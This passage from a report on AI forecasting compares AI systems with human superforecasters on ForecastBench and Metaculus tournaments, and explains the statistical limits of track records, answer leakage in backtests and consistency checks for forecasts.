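Adding questions can even make predictions worse, as extra factors did for the strike forecaster. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations has 500,500 numbers to estimate, but the Challenge provided only 2,121 children to learn from. The same problem appears in Cantrell and colleagues' results, where the one-variable model beat the model their procedure selected for 31% of outcomes, even though it was among the candidates. Some of the error was therefore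 avoidable, and a median R² of 0.03 isn't necessarily the best anyone could do. They also didn't test newer methods, such as networks trained in advance on many other tables of data.

Government registries can cover a whole country, which solves the shortage of cases, but they record what officials need rather than what predicts a person's future. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that compared predictions of births and adoptions from a small survey and a large registry. The survey did better, mainly because it had asked people whether they intended to have children.

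Other kinds of data may also contain information that standard surveys miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The result comes from one generation in one country, but it suggests that some things look unpredictable only because the relevant information hasn't been measured.

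The remedy for unmeasurable events is to wait and look again. By the middle of Charles's bad term, his parents or his online school could have seen that he was falling behind, and a forecast made then would have had a good chance of being right. A system with live data could update its prediction then, but it would be predicting a few weeks ahead instead of six years.

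## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

In three public comparisons in 2026, the best AI forecasters came close to strong human forecasters, and in one an AI won. A year earlier, professional forecasters were clearly ahead. The significance of the 2026 results depends on how good the humans were and whether they answered the same questions as the AIs.

### How a leading system makes a forecast

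In July 2026, the highest-ranked AI on the ForecastBench test came from the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works. A language model first splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For the Fed's January decision, the sub-questions might include whether inflation is slowing and what each voting official has said since October. The system then retrieves recent documents and discards any that seem irrelevant or out of date. Several models each make a forecast from the remaining documents, and a final model uses their reasoning to produce one probability.

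As with the subagents' reports, no later step can recover what the filter discards. But the last model sees the other models' reasons, and sharing reasons improved the results in Li and colleagues' experiment with divided evidence.

GreeneiBot2, which won a tournament for bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in spring 2026, does more of its research in parallel. According to its developer, it queries a news service and several AI search tools at once. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and has a model read them, which should help it get the exact wording right. For a question with a numerical answer, it builds a probability distribution with extra weight on especially likely values. It checks that each forecast obeys the site's rules, repeats the process several times and combines the results. Metaculus repeats the developer's description but doesn't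 claim that any part of the method explains the win.

Metaculus runs dozens of much simpler bots of its own, which all use the same prompt with different models. The prompt includes a news summary and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes" before it gives a probability.

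Most of the winning developers adjust their AI's forecasts afterwards, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a summary of its research from spring 2026. They average several forecasts, correct the probabilities for known miscalibration, and set a minimum and a maximum. These limits reduce the logarithmic score's penalty for confident mistakes. Software bugs also lower scores. One developer lost about $500 in prize money to a bug that affected only a rare type of question.

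### ForecastBench and its two-year-old human forecasts

Half the questions on ForecastBench are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The institute's test of Cassi AI's system gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

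AI systems first matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, in May. These questions suit machines because they mostly involve looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for dataset questions only. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi AI's system had just become the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

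Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the distinction, noting that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database can settle. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the example is fair.

The human forecasts are the weakest part of the comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have known outcomes. The AI systems have answered up to 3,076 market questions, but none of those 57.

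The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench compares each with the market price. On their market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi AI's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The two intervals mostly overlap.

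This method assumes that beating the market was equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is near 50%, but that the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' margin by less than 0.001. A change in the markets' accuracy would be harder to correct for. Prediction markets have grown a lot since 2024, and if their prices have become more accurate, the AI had a harder task than the superforecasters did.

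Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. These conditions probably made them less accurate, but the benchmark uses the median of all their forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's.

The published scores also need careful interpretation. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to a change in the average difficulty of the question pool, which the index uses as its reference point.

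### Forecasting or copying the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an entry can do well on market questions by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The human superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned using them.

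Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the market when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

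Dominus describes the 442 entries as less accurate than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more recent and somewhat more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Comparing the entries with the price they were shown is fairer, and 75% of those on the public leaderboard still do no better than a forecaster who copied that price.

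Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Fed rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was about as accurate as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s.

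One such success is worth little. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters gained 0.0064 on the Brier score, and they risked an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The test was also only a backtest, but it illustrates that a forecaster who copies market prices can't notice when the market is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026. This should remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment expects the same problems to return unless the humans can also discuss and update their forecasts.

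### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus's FutureEval series is a more direct test, because people and bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of these, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so lucky answers on the 99 couldn't affect the choice. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions.

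The result is a head-to-head score, which for a yes/no question is 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores. A negative score means that the Pros did better. At −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% where the Pros gave 70%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it 69%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
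| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead. The interval in the table is estimated from that p-value. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but its interval is wider, and a real lead of several points for either side remains possible.

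The improvement since 2025 is much larger than chance would explain, but some commentary still relies on earlier results. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but that statement covered only the four seasons up to mid-2025.

In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average was close. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers (3.47) and behind on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). These differences may be noise, since only 21 questions had continuous numerical answers and nine were multiple-choice.

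Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The rankings use total points, which penalises missed questions. GreeneiBot2 missed five questions in spring and came tenth, although its average score nearly matched the ninth-placed Pro's (20.49 against 20.57).

Combining forecasts helps explain why the bot team came so close to the Pros when most single bots trailed them. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. The median forecast of a large team is close to that of a typical member, and most of these bots were much weaker than the best.

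### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a four-month forecasting contest with about fifty questions, open to people and machines. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the first time an AI had won, which Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance, as Astral Codex Ten reported in July.

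The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval about the best humans, because anyone can enter and the strongest forecasters may not take part. Luck also has a large effect on the rankings because there are so few questions. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen from the spring top ten to 40th.

The scoring also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for longer. A bot can revise all its forecasts every day, while a person with a job may take a week to notice some news. The bot's speed is an advantage in practice, but it means a bot could win the Cup without better judgement than the people it beats.

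### Are the best humans already near the limit?

After reaching parity with human forecasters in 2026, AI could surpass them or level off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that most of the remaining error in human forecasts is unavoidable.

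The tournaments can't yet settle this. The spring FutureEval interval was less than half as wide as the one from mid-2025, with a similar number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts must have become much more alike. This would be expected if both teams were near the floor, but also if they relied on the same news and market prices, or if the questions were easier. People also increasingly use AI for their research, which makes the human forecasts less independent of AI.

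AI forecasters have been improving. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. The projection covered general-purpose models with a standard prompt, which are usually weaker than specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear within a year or two whether progress continues past the human level. If it does, the best humans were not near the floor on forecasting error.

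The comparisons also leave out important long-range questions, because all of them score forecasts over weeks or months. A forecaster at the British startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting several years ahead, but few AI forecasters have existed long enough to test this.

Another gap is in conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on them, but had no recent measurements.

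### How much comes from fresh data?

Switching off a model's web search only partly separates data from reasoning. It removes fresh data, but the model still has everything it learned from its training text.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the 2026 football World Cup. Seven models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off, with and without search, giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Their Brier scores use the same 0-to-2 scale as the Good Judgment Project's.

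| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.667 |
| Average model without search, a day before | 0.535 |
| Average model with search, a day before | 0.512 |
| Bookmakers' final odds | 0.498 |

Search improved the score by 0.023, a small but statistically significant gain. About 85% of the models' improvement over blind guessing came without search, but blind guessing is a very low standard. If the bookmakers' odds are close to the best anyone can do, search provided about 60% of the improvement still possible.

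The test may understate the value of search because the models did not always use it. Schröder and colleagues detected a search in only 84.5% of the forecasts that allowed one, and in fewer than half for one model. Forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of 24 helped even less than search, improving the score by just 0.002, even though line-ups and late injuries become known in that time.

The information the models found may also matter more than their reasoning about it. When they could search, their explanations mentioned betting odds 60 percentage points more often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search and two hours to go, scored 0.497, practically the same as the bookmakers, but it may have reached that score partly by reading their odds.

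Football is also easy to forecast from memory, since strong teams tend to stay strong for years. Current information made far more difference on ForecastBench's market questions. The benchmark runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Their typical Brier score, converted from Dominus's index figures, was 0.235 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.102 with it. Copying the price would have given about 0.085. But a market price already contains the research and reasoning of everyone who has traded, so this experiment can't separate the effect of data from the effect of reasoning either.

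### Search tools, models and private data

Developers in bot tournaments choose different models and sources, so their results can be compared. Metaculus found that no search provider had a consistent advantage across three seasons. Developers who used more research sources tended to score better, with prize winners averaging about 1.7 sources and other developers 1.0. Repeated searches, each building on the previous results, also tended to work better than a single search.

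These are correlations, and developers who add a second source may also be more careful in other ways. Metaculus's spring 2026 survey covered about 42 bots and 33 features, so one or two features would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level even if none had any effect. Metaculus treats the survey mainly as a source of ideas to test.

The choice of model made the biggest difference in earlier seasons. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and that no prompt can raise a weak model to the level of a leading one. These findings don't isolate the effect of better reasoning, because newer models usually also have more recent training data.

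Metaculus concluded from its fall 2025 tournament that the scaffold matters more once most competitors use leading models. Spring 2026 was the first season in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten. The best of them used GPT-5.1 and one news service. The systems ranked above it could use equally good models, so they probably gained from researching more widely, combining forecasts or adjusting them better afterwards.

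Some companies hope to gain an advantage from data that others lack. Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled data sets that general-purpose models can't easily reach. Preseen is trying to score pundits on their past predictions to decide whose opinions to use. Developers can also rerun a system on past questions with altered instructions or data to see which changes would have improved its forecasts. People can't do this because they can't forget the outcomes, and the method works only if the model hasn't learned them either.

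Private data has not been decisive so far. Jeffrey Liang, who won the summer Cup, built his bot alone in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One win over about fifty questions could be luck, but his bot was also leading a separate $50,000 competition for AI systems in September. If expensive data gave a large advantage on this kind of question, a cheap system would be unlikely to lead both competitions.

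That result may reflect the choice of questions more than the value of private data. Metaculus questions are about public events, which the press covers widely, so much of the useful information is free. A hedge fund predicting one company's sales could gain much more from private spending records. No public tournament has tested AI systems on such questions with and without private data.

In general, a forecaster needs fresh information on most current events, but the leading AI systems can all find much the same public information. Differences between them therefore depend mostly on the model and on how well the scaffold uses what it finds. For the same reason, their advantage over people probably comes less from secret sources than from reading more of the public record.

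### Cost and speed

AI forecasters are far cheaper than human ones, even at equal accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. FutureSearch charged $8 for its forecast about the common cold.

Simple systems cost even less. In the World Cup test, search added an average of 11 cents and four seconds to each forecast. A charity or small business could therefore get forecasts on questions it would never hire a team of experts to answer, and could update them whenever something changed.

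Low prices also make it easy to get a second AI forecast, but it may not be independent of the first. On a question about the common cold, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch's gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The human's agreement is more reassuring than the second system's because AI forecasts can be highly correlated. In the World Cup test, forecasts by models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging all seven improved on the typical model by only 0.005.

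### Trading profits

Some claims for AI forecasters rest on trading profits. A founder of Preseen, named by Hürriyet Daily News as Theo Summer, turned $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. According to the Hindustan Times, this was the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and Astral Codex Ten says the company also claims to be beating the stock market.

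These figures come largely from the companies themselves, which use them to attract customers. People also rarely hear about the traders whose AI lost money. If every bet on Kalshi were fairly priced, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most about 1 in 55,000 with any strategy. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if this trader had been picked in advance, but he came to public attention because of his profit, and Kalshi has a very large number of users. If a million people each staked $35 on such a strategy, up to about 18 would be expected to succeed by luck alone.

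Skill probably played a part, since Preseen's bots also placed second and fifth in the spring FutureEval bot tournament. But beating a market is a different task from beating the best forecasters. A trader can bet only on the few questions where the price looks wrong, and the people on the other side of the bet may be casual gamblers. A bot can also scan hundreds of markets a week, so it may profit from mistakes that a skilled person would have recognised but never had time to find. Preseen missed the top five in the summer Cup.

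Such returns are also hard to repeat. The Preseen founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't multiply his money again in the same way, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors with similar systems were arriving. As more of these systems trade, prices should become more accurate, so the market will be harder to beat and forecasters who copy its prices will do better.

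## How to check forecasts that no person can retrace

Checking an AI forecaster by reading its reasoning is rarely practical. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions, and the models' research logs fill more than 100 gigabytes. Users therefore have to judge such systems mainly by how the forecasts turn out.

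### The price of a track record

In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either way. If the lead and the variation between questions stayed the same, it would take roughly 800 questions to narrow the interval enough to exclude zero.

With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.984 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 3.62/1.984 = 1.825 points. Multiplying by √99 gives the standard deviation of the gap on a single question, about 18.16 points. For the interval around a gap of 1.25 to just exclude zero, the number of questions n has to satisfy

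1.96 × 18.16/√n = 1.25, so n = (1.96 × 18.16/1.25)² ≈ 810.

Even with 810 questions, a test would detect a true lead of 1.25 points only half the time, because the measured gap would come out below 1.25 as often as above it. An 80% chance of detection requires adding 0.84 to the 1.96:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.16/1.25)² ≈ 1,650.

Metaculus runs the tournament three times a year. At 99 shared questions each time, 810 questions would take almost three years and 1,650 would take five and a half. By then, the result would describe systems that nobody uses any more. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that developers may change their bots even during a season. Large gaps take far fewer questions to establish. By the same calculation, fewer than 20 would have been enough for the 20-point gap of mid-2025.

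Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out the equivalent price for Brier scores. If the market says b, the forecaster says p and the outcome is x (1 or 0), the forecaster's advantage on that question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only x is random, so the variance is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the event's true probability. For toss-up questions on which the forecaster differs from the market by 15 percentage points, a one-sided test needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01. A forecaster who differs from the market by 15 points and always gives the true probability gains an average of only 0.15² = 0.0225 per question, so an advantage of 0.02 is already strong. In one simulation, three forecasters designed to know more than the market made about 350 forecasts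 each, and none had a statistically significant lead.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. If twenty questions all depend on one election that could go either way, a forecaster who honestly says 50% each time scores 0.25. Someone who answers as if one party were certain to win scores either 0 (perfect) or 1. That is worse on average (0.5) but gives an even chance of finishing first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the leader among many entrants may be there because of this kind of overconfidence. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Testing over several separate periods makes this gamble less attractive, since it has to succeed every time.

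Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are toss-ups and half are about events with a 5% chance. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster with no skill scores 0.25 on the toss-ups. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the toss-ups averages 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the toss-ups averages about 0.10. A government that wants warnings of disasters should prefer the first forecaster despite the worse average, so it needs to score rare events separately.

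A track record is useful only if nobody can edit it afterwards. In Foresight Arena, each forecaster first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint computed from its forecasts and a secret random number. After the deadline it reveals the forecasts and the number, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the forecasts haven't changed. But anyone can register, so a developer could enter twenty forecasters and advertise only the one that happened to score best.

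### How backtests leak answers

Developers who want to compare two versions of a system can't wait three years, so they backtest them on events that have already happened. In 2024, a team at the Center for AI Safety claimed to have built a superhuman forecaster. In its backtest on 177 questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. Danny Halawi, who has also built AI forecasters, reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, confirming a lead of 0.0018 would take about 43,000 questions, even if no answers had leaked.

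The choice of test questions can give away the answers. If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, the answer has to be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published test sets. One set contained only questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a war could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

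Writing questions from old news reports creates a different problem, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself hints at the answer. Even simple programs could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in that set correctly by exploiting such shortcuts. A test that uses settled questions should include only those for which every possible answer could be verified by the test date. Questions written afterwards must also be ones that someone could plausibly have asked at the time.

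Search engines also leak later information, even when the user restricts the dates. Web pages are edited without a change to their publication date, and old articles appear beside new headlines. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Deleting pages that contain later information doesn't fix the ranking, because every page in the results could be old and unedited.

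The third source of leaks is the model's training text. Developers publish cutoff dates as guidance, not as a guarantee that the text contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. That may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release. They acknowledge they haven't proved that any of these leaks raised the published scores.

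Telling a model to ignore later events it already knows about doesn't work well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites research showing that a model told to do this doesn't forecast like one that never knew about those events.

### Measuring a leak

A common check compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier questions, testers suspect that it had memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. When they split each model's questions by date, four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after allowing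 for the human crowd's accuracy. Testers relying on the usual check would have wrongly suspected those four of memorisation.

This is because a model legitimately knows more about the month after its training ended than about the following year. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either, because the older questions might have been harder and leaked answers might have offset the difficulty. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from question difficulty. If a model averages 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, the scores are consistent with an average without leaked answers anywhere from 0.15 to 1, and asking more questions doesn't narrow that range.

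Even a partial leak can inflate a score a lot. If an honest forecaster would have said 40% and the event happened, the Brier score would be 0.36. If a faint memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. More generally, moving a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Leaks therefore inflate scores most on questions with surprising, widely reported outcomes, which are also the questions a good forecaster would most like to do well on.

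A study by Li and colleagues shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. They gave models 3,000 past Polymarket questions without search and found that Claude models scored about the same before and after the cutoff. They concluded that memory had little overall effect, but by Zhang and Stadie's argument, this doesn't follow. They also counted questions settled from 30 June 2025 as "post-cutoff" for every model, though the study lists later cutoffs for three of its four Claude models, one as late as January 2026. Some "post-cutoff" questions may therefore have been settled before those models' cutoffs.

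Testers need information from outside the backtest to measure a leak. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. Error should rise gradually as legitimate knowledge goes out of date, but it should jump at the cutoff if the model had memorised answers up to that date. This test measures leakage only near the cutoff, where it may be unusually small because little has been written yet about the latest events.

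They also propose comparing the model with a related one whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Suppose the first model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the related model's error rises by 0.04. The related model can't have memorised the answers, so its 0.04 rise measures the other effects, and the remaining 0.02 is leakage. This works only if, leaked answers aside, both models' information becomes less useful at the same rate. A weak comparison model with little information about any period would make leakage look larger than it is.

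In a test with deliberately contaminated models, these methods detected the leaks, tracked their size and did not flag a clean model. Among current leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs, though they could have missed small leaks.

### Backtests designed to prevent leaks

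Wang, Wang and Deng built FABench to let AI forecasters search freely without finding information from after the forecast date. Its first set has 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The forecasters can search about 20 million news pages that an automatic crawler saved before that date. The search ranking also uses only text from before then, so a page's later popularity can't raise its position. The forecasters can also search the live web for other sources, but a language model first checks each page for information from after 1 July. This model has no access to the question or the answer, and it withholds any page it can't date with confidence.

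That last rule matters because a filter with access to the answer can distort the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter removed a genuine award prediction, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the result. Another test set, Hindcast, included only markets for which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A forecaster tested on it would rarely face a question where the available discussion favored the wrong outcome.

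FABench's filter withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. The developers rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully and found 14 that had passed the filter but revealed later information. At that rate, a forecaster that looked at 20 screened pages would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leak might not be relevant to its question.

The saved news pages are a way to check whether this mattered, since they can't contain later information. The table shows some of the results, converted to Brier scores.

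| Model | No search | Saved pages only | Saved pages and screened web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

Across the eight models, the saved pages alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from searching, so most of the benefit can't come from leaks in web search. Most of the models were released after 1 July, so their training data might still include some outcomes. But if they would otherwise have scored at least as well as always forecasting 50%, having those outcomes in training can't have improved even the best no-search score by more than about 0.048.

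FABench is an imperfect backtest. People or programs that could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions in the first set. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with market prices on only 54 questions. Six of the models scored close to the market, some slightly above it, but that is far too few questions to show which was better.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Testers can catch some errors before the outcome is known by asking related questions separately and checking whether the answers are consistent. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one number is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. Similarly, the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, and the chance that a strike ends by Friday can't exceed the chance that it ends by the following Sunday.

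Inconsistent forecasts always contain some error. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 120%, the two forecasts are off by a total of at least 20 percentage points. The average squared error is smallest when this total is split evenly, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. The forecaster's expected Brier score, averaged over the pair, is therefore at least 0.01 above the error floor, whatever the true probability is.

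Lukas Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and found inconsistencies even between the probabilities given to an event and to its opposite. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the checks to ten rules and measured all violations on one scale. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could earn from them without risk. If the forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1.

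Their formula assumes that prices move as the trader bets, so the profits are smaller. For an event given probability a and its opposite given b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This gives 0.010 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which counts as just failing, and 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the second is nearly six times as bad on this scale. Near 0 or 1, a small difference in probability can separate a rare event from a practically impossible one.

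Researchers tested forecasters built from eight 2024 language models with different prompts, giving each forecaster up to 5,000 groups of related questions. The questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, such as those for conditional probabilities, but consistency with other rules was a poor guide to accuracy.

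The correlation is across models of very different ability, and we would expect stronger models to do better on both measures. It doesn't show that making a forecaster more consistent improves its accuracy, and a further experiment suggests that it doesn't. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the system was built to satisfy, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

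Consistency checks can catch a bad forecaster, but a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster always gives rain an 80% chance and dry weather a 20% chance. The probabilities add up to 100%, but the expected Brier score is 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A detailed and completely coherent picture of the economy can be just as wrong.

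Consistency checks are still useful for questions that nobody can score yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts for events up to 2028, so developers can test for contradictions now.

### Questions that track records don't cover

A policymaker usually wants to know what will happen if she takes some action. A track record on such conditional questions takes more forecasts to build, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, collecting 810 scored forecasts takes about 4,050 questions. Asking both what happens if a bill passes and what happens if it fails guarantees one scored answer. But the policymaker wants to know the difference between the two outcomes, which nobody will ever observe.

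Even accurate conditional forecasts may not answer her question. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is weakening. If it is, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning the next election and the market has a 40% chance of crashing. If it isn't, those chances are 40% and 10%. The election has no effect on the market. The correct forecast is then a 30% chance of a crash if the opposition wins and 17.5% if it loses, because an opposition victory is a sign of a weak economy. A reader could easily mistake this difference for evidence that electing the opposition raises the risk of a crash.

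Forecasting separately for a weak and a strong economy removes the false effect, because in each case the chance of a crash is the same whoever wins. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see this as a way to make causal forecasts. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to go through, but an AI system could forecast every one at moderate cost. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The list of factors must also include everything that affects both the election and the market, and no amount of computing can confirm that it does.

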